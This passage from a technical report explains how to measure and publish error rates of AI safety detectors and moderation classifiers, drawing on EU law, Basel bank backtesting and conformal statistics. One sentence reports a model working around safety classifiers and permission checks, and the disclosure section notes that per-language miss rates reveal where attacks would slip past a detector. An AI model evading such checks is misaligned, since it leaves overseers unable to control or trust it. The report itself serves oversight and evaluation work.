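A high detection rate can also apply to a narrow set of attacks. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that, after a new jailbreak led to US export controls on Anthropic's models, the company added a classifier to Fable 5 that blocks that technique "in over 99% of cases". Because Anthropic built the classifier for this technique, the figure is weak evidence of how well it would block new ones.

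OpenAI's summary of its GPT-6 Astra tests covers the model's own answers rather than a separate detector. OpenAI reports that Astra responds more safely to unsafe requests than GPT-5.6 Sol and refuses fewer harmless ones. The requests came from production traffic and from testers trying to provoke harmful answers. Because they were selected to be difficult, the results are useful for comparing the two models but don't show how often either fails in ordinary use.

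#### Traffic that no detector checked

Even an accurate miss rate covers only the traffic that the detector scores. Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 Risk Report that its biology classifiers had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). Any harmful replies in those exchanges would be missing from the measured miss rate because the classifiers never scored them. A company that reports error rates should therefore also report what share of its traffic the detector covers.

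Anthropic reports that its internal monitoring caught Claude Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers or permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. This figure includes only detected cases, so the true rate could be higher. Readers would need the monitor's miss rate to estimate how much higher.

### What EU law requires of online platforms

The European Union's Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022, requires some error reporting from online services that moderate users' content. Under Article 15(1)(e), a service that uses automated moderation must publish indicators of that moderation's accuracy and possible error rate. Article 42(2)(c) requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to break these indicators down by each of the member states' 24 official languages.

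This is close to reporting by regime, with each language treated as a regime. The largest platforms must publish reports every six months, and the European Commission has issued common templates that apply to data collected from July 2025.

However, the Act does not define accuracy or error, so the meaning of the figures depends on how a platform calculates them. A platform could report the share of automated removals that it reverses after an appeal, or the share of all posts that the system handled correctly. The following invented example compares both measures with the underlying error rates in two languages, each with a million posts.

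| | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful posts | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Harmful posts removed | 8,000 | 3,000 |
| Harmless posts removed | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Removals reversed on appeal | 500 | 100 |
| Share of removals reversed | 5.6% | 2.5% |
| Share of removals that were wrong | 11% | 25% |
| False alarm rate | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Miss rate | 20% | 70% |
| Share of all posts handled correctly | 99.7% | 99.2% |

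The system misses far more harm in language B than in language A, and a larger share of its removals are wrong. It still looks better in language B when judged by the share of removals reversed, because only a tenth of the users with a wrongly removed post appealed successfully, compared with half in language A. Users might appeal less often because the appeal form is badly translated or because they don't expect an answer.

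Overall accuracy is no more helpful. In language B, the system classifies 99.2% of posts correctly but misses 70% of the harmful ones. A system that removed nothing would be 99.0% accurate.

A platform can avoid the problem with appeals by having reviewers check a random sample of removals in each language. That would reveal that 11% of removals are wrong in language A and 25% in language B. But readers could still mistake this for a difference in the false alarm rate, which is the same in both languages. The share of wrong removals is higher in language B only because the system removes fewer harmful posts there.

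A platform can't estimate its miss rate from removed posts alone, just as an AI company can't estimate its own from reviewed alarms. The platform must also sample posts that it left up. The Commission's public database of moderation decisions can't supply that sample, because it records only cases in which a platform restricted something.

### Sampled estimates of what users see

Some platforms check content that their detectors left up. They draw a random sample of views, ask reviewers whether the content broke the rules, and publish the share that did, which they call prevalence. This corresponds to the delivered-harm rate because it counts only harmful content that reached users. Because the sample is drawn from views, popular posts get more weight.

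Meta's first published estimate of this measure for hate speech on Facebook, for the third quarter of 2020, was 0.10% to 0.11% of views. YouTube's first published estimate, for the fourth quarter of that year, was that 0.16% to 0.18% of views were of videos that broke its rules. Both were worldwide averages, so the rates in some languages could have been much higher.

Unlike figures based on removals, these estimates include harm that no detector flagged and no user reported. Meta also reported that its systems had found 94.7% of the hate speech it acted on in the third quarter of 2020 before any user reported it. That figure leaves out hate speech that Meta never acted on, so it is not a detection rate and could be high even if the systems missed most hate speech.

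A sampled estimate of the share of views that are of harmful content doesn't measure a detector's miss rate. Suppose 1,000 in every million views are of harmful content. If removals prevented another 9,000 harmful views, the system missed 10% of the potential harmful views. If they prevented only 1,000, it missed half. The published figure is 0.1% in both cases, and nobody can observe how many views a removed post would have received. The estimate can also fall without any change in the detector, because fewer people post harmful content.

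An AI company could estimate delivered harm in a similar way, by having reviewers or a stronger model label a random sample of conversations. Precise estimates need many labels because harm is rare. With simple random sampling, a 95% confidence interval of 0.10% to 0.11% requires about 1.6 million labelled items. The same precision in each of the EU's 24 official languages would require about 39 million in total. Sampling high-scoring items more heavily, as in the audits described earlier, can reduce these numbers somewhat.

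## How to report error rates regime by regime

A company that publishes a false alarm rate for every language also has to say which of those rates are within budget. By chance, a measured rate can be over budget when the detector's true rate is within it, or the reverse. Banks have the same problem with their loss forecasts, and regulators deal with it through backtesting, which compares past forecasts with the losses that followed.

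### The traffic-light test

The Basel Committee sets international standards for bank capital. Under the Committee's *Internal models approach*, a bank counts the days in the past 250 on which its loss exceeded its 99% value-at-risk. An accurate model produces 2.5 such days on average. The count puts the bank in one of three zones, and the zone affects the multiplier used to calculate its required capital. The probabilities in the table come from the Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach*.

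| Zone | Exceedances in 250 days | Capital multiplier | Probability if the true rate is 1% | Probability if the true rate is 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0–4 | 1.50 | 89% | 44% |
| Amber | 5–9 | 1.70–1.92 | 11% | 53% |
| Red | 10 or more | 2.00 | 0.03% | 3% |

A model with twice the permitted exceedance rate falls in the green zone 44% of the time and in the red zone only 3% of the time. The Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) explains that there are three zones instead of one pass mark because, with only 250 days of data, a pass mark strict enough to catch most bad models would also fail many good ones. The amber zone covers results that either kind of model could plausibly produce. The Basel Committee's *Application guidance*, an earlier version of the rules, requires a bank in this zone to show that its model is sound, and describes results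 for separate parts of the bank's trading as especially useful evidence.

The current rules also test each trading desk, but much more loosely. A desk loses the right to use its own model if it has more than 12 exceedances in a year at the 99% level, or more than 30 at the 97.5% level. Based on the Committee's probabilities, a desk with four times the permitted exceedance rate at the 99% level would still stay within the limit of 12 about 80% of the time. Testing the parts separately therefore helps only if those tests can detect a failure.

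We can calculate the same zones for a detector. The amber zone begins at the lowest count for which an accurate model would have at least a 95% chance of producing that many exceedances or fewer. The red zone begins at the lowest count for which that chance is at least 99.99%. For 1,000 independent harmless conversations and a 1% false alarm budget, amber begins at 15 false alarms and red at 24. A detector with a true false alarm rate of 2% would be green 10% of the time and red 21% of the time.

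Under the bank rules, a day counts as an exceedance if the bank cannot calculate its loss or its forecast for that day. An AI company could usefully copy this rule by counting a harmful conversation as missed if its detector never scored it, so that switching the detector off could not improve the reported miss rate.

### Testing one rate against its budget

Paul Kupiec, an economist, proposed a formal test of the overall exceedance rate in 1995. Campbell (2005), in *A Review of Backtesting and Backtesting Procedures*, describes how it works. Suppose x of n items are errors, so the measured rate is p̂ = x/n. The test compares how probable that result would be at the measured rate and at the budget α:

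LR = 2 × ln[ ((1 − p̂) / (1 − α))^(n − x) × (p̂ / α)^x ].

The LR statistic is zero when the measured rate equals the budget and grows as the measured rate moves away from the budget. If the true rate equals the budget, LR exceeds 3.84 only about 5% of the time in large samples, so a higher value is evidence that the true rate differs from the budget.

Suppose a detector with a 1% false alarm budget flags 17 of 1,000 harmless conversations. The measured rate is 1.7%, and

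LR = 2 × [983 × ln(0.983/0.99) + 17 × ln(1.7)] = 2 × (−6.98 + 9.02) ≈ 4.1.

This is above 3.84, so the test rejects the claim that the true rate is 1%. With 16 false alarms, LR would be 3.1 and the test would not reject the claim.

Passing Kupiec's test is weak evidence that a detector is within budget. The next table shows how often the test would fail to detect a false alarm rate of 2%, twice the budget.

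| Harmless items tested | False alarms needed to reject a 1% rate as too low | Probability of missing a true rate of 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 86% |
| 250 | 7 | 76% |
| 500 | 10 | 46% |
| 1,000 | 17 | 22% |
| 2,000 | 30 | 4% |

How well the test detects an excessive error rate depends more on the number of errors the budget allows than on the number of items. A 1% budget allows five errors in 500 harmless items, and a 5% miss budget allows five in 100 harmful items. In both cases, the test fails to detect a rate of twice the budget about 45% of the time.

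Banks have the same difficulty. Campbell reports that one year of data gives only a 65% chance of detecting a model with three times the permitted rate of exceedances, and two years about 90%. Campbell puts the one-year cutoff at eight exceedances, but the 65% fits a cutoff of seven. With a cutoff of eight, the Basel probabilities imply a chance slightly below 50%.

Kupiec's test also rejects error rates that are too low. With 1,000 harmless items and a 1% budget, it rejects a detector that raises four or fewer false alarms. That detector is within budget, but its threshold may be stricter than necessary and let more harm through. The operator should therefore report whether a detector failed because its rate was too high or too low. If there are no errors, the formula contains zero to the power of zero, which the operator should treat as 1.

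### Errors that come in clusters

A detector can meet its budget exactly and still make its errors in bursts. Peter Christoffersen's 1998 test checks for bursts by comparing the error rate just after an error with the rate at other times. If errors are independent, the two rates should be about the same.

Suppose 1,000 harmless conversations, in order of arrival, include ten false alarms. The measured rate exactly matches a 1% target, so Kupiec's statistic is zero. But four of the ten come directly after another false alarm, so the rate is 40% after a false alarm (4 of 10) and 0.6% otherwise (6 of 989). Christoffersen's statistic is twice the logarithm of the ratio of the sequence's probability with two separate rates to its probability with one shared rate. Here it is about 25, far above the cutoff of 3.84.

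This test sees only neighbouring items. The dynamic-quantile test, which Robert Engle and Simone Manganelli published in 2004, can use anything known before the outcome. It fits a regression such as

errₜ − α = b₀ + b₁ × errₜ₋₁ + b₂ × q̂ₜ,

where errₜ is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, and q̂ₜ is the forecast. If the forecasts are sound, nothing known in advance should predict the errors, so every coefficient should be close to zero. For a detector, the operator could replace q̂ₜ with the language, the product or the age of the account.

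The choice of test made a large difference in Schmitt's market data. Schmitt tested 21 combinations of forecasting model and calibration method at the 2.5% budget, counting no calibration as a method. Seventeen passed Kupiec's test, but only one, the GARCH model with regime weighting, passed the dynamic-quantile test. Most of the others had an acceptable overall error rate, but their errors were partly predictable.

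A cluster of exceedances can have a single cause, which affects how the regulator or operator should respond. In its earlier guidance, the Basel Committee notes that a sudden change in the market can produce many exceedances for the same reason, and that the right response may be to update the model quickly. This happened in March 2020, when many banks had numerous exceedances at once. According to *Banks' Backtesting Exceptions during the COVID-19 Crash*, a Federal Reserve note, these exceedances would have increased capital requirements that had already risen sharply, and regulators used their discretion to prevent the further increase.

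A detector may raise a burst of false alarms because one customer sent forty similar harmless requests. Counting false alarms by account would reduce that burst to one event. A burst across many accounts more likely means that harmless traffic has changed.

### Choosing regimes before seeing the results

An operator who searches for a failing regime after seeing the results will probably find one even if none exists. Suppose a detector's true false alarm rate is exactly 1% in each of 100 groups, and the operator tests 500 harmless items per group. Each group has about a 3% chance of producing at least ten false alarms, enough for Kupiec's test to reject the 1% rate, and there is about a 96% chance that at least one group will do so. An operator who chooses groups after seeing the results can also hide a failing group by merging it with a larger one that passes.

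The operator should therefore publish the list of regimes before collecting the test data. Each regime should depend only on information available before the detector decides, such as the language of a request or the product it came through. Conversations that users later complained about would not qualify as a regime, because wrongly blocked users are more likely to complain, so the false alarm rate in that group would be high for any detector.

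*Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how grouping by outcome can mislead. The prediction ranges in the example had exactly the right error rate for every input, but a diagnostic that grouped cases by the value of the outcome still reported a violation, because extreme outcomes fall outside even a correct range more often.

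Even with a fixed list, testing more regimes raises the chance that at least one interval misses its true rate. With four regimes and two error rates, a report contains eight intervals. If each has a 95% chance of containing its true rate and they are independent, the chance that at least one misses is 34%. Simultaneous intervals are wide enough that all of them contain their true rates at least 95% of the time. The simplest way to get them is a Bonferroni correction.

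Gao did not claim this kind of protection in the audit of activation monitors. Several groups in the AgentDojo test were too small to calibrate separately, so Gao reported their results only as diagnostics.

### Summary figures that hide the failing regime

Operators with dozens of regimes will want a single figure for how evenly a detector performs. Schmitt's measure, the average distance from the budget, doesn't show whether error rates are above or below the budget, or how far off the worst one is. Two rows from the market test illustrate this problem. Both have an average distance of 0.54 percentage points from a 1% budget.

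| | GARCH, regime-weighted | Tree model, PID |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance from budget | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Part from fifths above budget | 0.08 | 0.40 |
| Part from fifths below budget | 0.46 | 0.14 |
| Highest rate in any fifth | 1.42% | 2.85% |

The first method was mostly too cautious, and the second was mostly not cautious enough. Schmitt also defines a measure based on the largest deviation in any regime, but this too treats deviations above and below budget the same. The largest deviation in the GARCH row, 0.71 points, comes from days with too few exceedances. A report should give the highest rate, name its regime, and show the excess above budget separately from the shortfall below it.

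Braun and colleagues make the same separation without a list of regimes. They train a classifier to predict, from what is known about each case, whether an error will occur. If the error rate were α for every case, no classifier could do better on new cases than always predicting α, so a classifier that does better has found cases with a different error rate.

Their recommended measure needs the classifier only to sort new cases into two groups, those it expects to be above budget and those it expects to be below. Let s and e be the first group's share of cases and its actual error rate, and s′ and e′ the same for the second group. The estimate is

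s × (e − α) + s′ × (α − e′).

The first term measures excess errors, and the second measures excess caution. Suppose an operator tests 10,000 harmless requests against a 1% false alarm budget. The classifier picks out 2,000 as risky, and 50 of these are false alarms (2.5%). The other 8,000 include 30 false alarms (0.375%). The first term is 0.2 × 1.5, or 0.3 percentage points, and the second is 0.8 × 0.625, or 0.5 points. The overall false alarm rate is 0.8%, so someone who saw only that figure would not know that a fifth of harmless requests had a false alarm rate two and a half times the budget.

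In a simulated test with a 10% error budget and 1,500 cases, Braun and colleagues' method estimated an average deviation of 9.1 points for ranges with incorrect error rates, where the true figure was 9.8. For ranges with the correct error rate everywhere, it estimated approximately zero. The usual approach, which sorts cases into clusters and averages the deviations, gave 1.6 points for the incorrect ranges and 1.4 for the correct ones. Only one of the eight features affected the error rate, so clusters based on all eight mixed good and bad cases.

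On average, the estimate is no higher than the true deviation, because a better classifier might find more. A low value therefore does not prove that error rates are even. A 1% budget would also leave only about a tenth as many errors to learn from. The method is best suited to finding regimes that nobody had thought of, which the operator can add to the list and test on new data.

### Checking the same regimes every month

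Checking repeatedly creates the same problem as checking many regimes. An operator whose true error rate exactly equals its budget, and who tests each week's data at the 5% level, has about a 93% chance of at least one false rejection in a year. Ordinary intervals calculated from all the data so far are also unreliable if the operator looks at them repeatedly and acts on the first one that excludes the budget.

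Li and Zhu (2026), in *Sequential Confidence Sets for Coverage-Constrained Conformal Model Selection*, construct intervals that remain valid however often someone looks. They designed the method to compare forecasting systems, but its first step applies directly to a detector with several regimes. For each regime, the operator keeps a running total S, which changes by 1 − τ after an error and by −τ after a correct decision, where τ is the highest rate the operator will tolerate. After A labelled cases from that regime, the interval for the average excess above τ is

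(S − b)/A to (S + b)/A.

The margin b grows more slowly than A, so the interval narrows as labels accumulate. Li and Zhu choose b so that, with a stated probability, every interval contains its true value at every moment. This guarantee holds even if traffic is unstable, but the regime must be known before each decision.

Each regime gets one of three verdicts. If the whole interval is at or below zero, the regime is certified as within its limit. If the whole interval is above zero, the regime has failed. Otherwise the verdict is inconclusive. A regime with no labelled cases has an infinitely wide interval, so its verdict is always inconclusive. Li and Zhu stress that a lack of evidence against a system does not show that it meets its target.

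They also prove that a rate exactly at the limit cannot be certified reliably, because any rule that rarely certifies a rate just above the limit must also rarely certify one exactly at it. In 1,000 simulations of a method whose rate was exactly at its 5% limit, each with 3,000 forecasts, the procedure certified the method once. When the rate is below the limit, certifying it takes about four times as many cases each time the gap between the rate and the limit is halved.

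Li and Zhu's solution is to choose a small tolerance in advance. An operator with a 1% budget might test against 1.2%, so that a detector with a true rate of 1% or less would eventually pass. The report has to state both figures, or readers will think the operator has certified a 1% rate.

Intervals that are valid at every moment have to be wider. In the same simulations, the average margin on either side of the estimate was 3.6 points after 750 forecasts and 1.9 points after 2,250. Margins are smaller when errors are rarer, but after a few thousand labels the interval would still be wide relative to a 1% budget. Like Fang's average since the start, an interval computed over a long good record barely moves after one bad week, so a monthly report should show the latest month's counts next to the cumulative result.

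### A worked report

The following example is invented. A company draws a random sample of 50,000 conversations from one month's traffic, and reviewers label all of them. The alarm unit is a conversation. The company had fixed four languages as regimes in advance, with a false alarm budget of 1% and a miss budget of 20% in each.

| | English | Spanish | Hindi | Swahili | All | Worst regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
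| Conversations | 35,000 | 10,000 | 4,500 | 500 | 50,000 | |
| Harmful | 350 | 100 | 90 | 5 | 545 | |
| Harmless | 34,650 | 9,900 | 4,410 | 495 | 49,455 | |
| Prevalence | 1.0% | 1.0% | 2.0% | 1.0% | 1.1% | |
| False alarms | 208 | 69 | 22 | 4 | 303 | |
| False alarm rate | 0.60% | 0.70% | 0.50% | 0.81% | 0.61% | Swahili |
| Interval | 0.49–0.73% | 0.48–0.97% | 0.25–0.88% | 0.11–2.71% | 0.52–0.72% | |
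| False alarm budget | Met | Met | Met | Too little data | Met | |
| Harmful, missed | 28 | 10 | 36 | 1 | 75 | |
| Miss rate | 8% | 10% | 40% | 20% | 14% | Hindi |
| Interval | 4–13% | 3–21% | 26–55% | 0–85% | 10–18% | |
| Miss budget | Met | Too little data | Not met | Too little data | Met | |
| Delivered harm | 0.08% | 0.10% | 0.80% | 0.20% | 0.15% | Hindi |

The ten intervals are exact Clopper–Pearson intervals, each with a confidence level of 99.5%, so that all ten contain their true rates with a probability of at least 95%. The verdict is "met" if the whole interval is within the budget, "not met" if the whole interval is above it, and "too little data" otherwise.

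The detector comfortably meets both budgets in the column for all conversations. But it misses 40% of harmful conversations in Hindi, and even the lower end of the interval, 26%, is over budget. Hindi accounts for 9% of all conversations and 48% of the harmful conversations the detector misses. The overall miss rate stays within budget because only 90 of the 545 harmful conversations are in Hindi. Hindi also has the lowest false alarm rate, so false alarm rates would not have revealed the problem.

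The measured Spanish miss rate of 10% is half the budget, but 100 harmful conversations are too few to rule out a true rate just above 20%. If the measured rate stayed the same, 200 harmful conversations would lower the upper end of the interval to about 17%.

The Swahili sample was too small to show that the detector met either budget, even if it had made no errors. At these confidence levels, an operator needs at least 597 harmless conversations without a false alarm to show that the false alarm rate is below 1%, and at least 27 harmful ones without a miss to show that the miss rate is below 20%. The sample had 495 harmless conversations and five harmful ones. At 1% prevalence, finding 27 harmful conversations takes about 2,700 reviews, so the company should sample a larger share of its Swahili traffic next time. It would then have to weight each language by its share of traffic when calculating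 the overall rates.

The intervals assume that conversations are independent. If a few accounts produced most of the Hindi conversations, the intervals would be too narrow. Schmitt deals with the same problem in market data by resampling blocks of 63 consecutive days instead of single days. A detector's operator could similarly resample whole accounts instead of single conversations.

### Wording the claims

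"Our detector has a 1% false alarm rate" could be a budget, a mathematical guarantee or a measurement. These need separate sentences, because a guarantee depends on assumptions about future traffic and a measurement describes traffic that has already passed. For the English conversations in the example, a company could write:

> We set the English threshold on 2 October 2026, using 3,000 harmless conversations drawn at random from September's traffic and labelled by hand. If future harmless conversations are independent and come from the same distribution, there is at least a 95% chance that this threshold flags no more than 1% of them. This guarantee lapses on 31 December 2026, or earlier if we change the model, the detector or the labelling rules, or if our drift alarm goes off. In a separate random sample from October, the detector flagged 208 of 34,650 harmless English conversations,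 or 0.60% (0.49% to 0.73%, one of ten simultaneous 95% intervals).

The assumption belongs in the same sentence as the guarantee, because readers may quote that sentence alone. The source of the calibration data matters as much as its date, because a threshold set on curated prompts can be badly wrong for real users from the first day, as Tehabsim's tests showed. An expiry date can't be derived from the mathematics, so the operator has to choose one based on how quickly its traffic changes. A change of model should always end the guarantee, since it tripled the false alarm rate in the CURA experiment.

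The report should also state whether the guarantee holds on average or with high probability, because a reader cannot infer one from the other. If the operator uses similarity or recency weights to set the threshold, the report should call the budget a target unless they can bound the coverage gap.

Gao proposes a fuller specification, with eight items that define any claim about a monitor:

- what the monitor predicts
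- what information a competing detector could have used
- which cases must not appear in both calibration and test data
- when the monitor reads its score
- the alarm unit
- the competing detector itself
- the calibration data and rule
- the costs of running the monitor and acting on its alarms

Changing any of these produces a different claim, which needs its own evidence or an argument that the old evidence still applies. Gao also labels a result "support-insufficient" when there are too few cases, as in the AgentDojo test.

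### What to publish and what to withhold

Attackers can use a detailed table to find where a detector is weak. Anyone who read the example would know to write harmful requests in Hindi. Keeping the table secret gives limited protection, because an attacker can learn much the same by sending a few dozen requests in each language. Secrecy could still slow down less persistent attackers, and it gives the company time to fix the problem.

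The risk comes mainly from miss rates, which attackers could use to find where an attack would succeed. False alarm rates are much less useful for that, and they matter most to the people whose harmless requests the detector blocks, so a company has little reason to withhold them. It could give the full table of miss rates to a regulator or outside auditor at once and publish the worst regime's rate without naming the regime. It could then name the regime once it has fixed the weakness, or after a set period if it has not. Without that deadline, a company could use security as a reason never to disclose a failure. The largest online platforms in the EU already have to publish error indicators by language, so disclosure at this level is not unusual.

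Another objection is that the rates for small groups are mostly noise. A newspaper could report that the detector misses 20% of harm in Swahili and 10% in Spanish, when the Swahili figure rests on one missed conversation out of five. When a group is below a minimum size that the operator set in advance, it is better to leave out the percentage and print the counts, the interval and the verdict "too little data". The usual remedy, merging small languages into an "other" category, can hide a serious failure in one language behind good results in the rest. If a group is so small that its figures would reveal something about a particular customer, only the auditor should see them.

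Reporting more groups also widens the simultaneous intervals, mainly because each group has fewer cases and less because of the correction for multiple intervals. Going from ten intervals to a hundred makes each about 24% wider if the sample sizes stay the same. Splitting one sample into ten equal parts makes the intervals more than three times as wide. An operator who wants finer breakdowns therefore mainly needs more labelled cases, and should label them first in regimes where a failure would do the most harm.

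An open verdict should also have consequences, or an operator could avoid bad results by collecting little data. The Basel approach to the amber zone suggests leaving the burden of proof with the operator. Until the Swahili sample is large enough, the company in the example could not claim that its detector meets its budgets in every language. In the meantime, it could send more Swahili conversations to human reviewers, which would also supply the missing labels.
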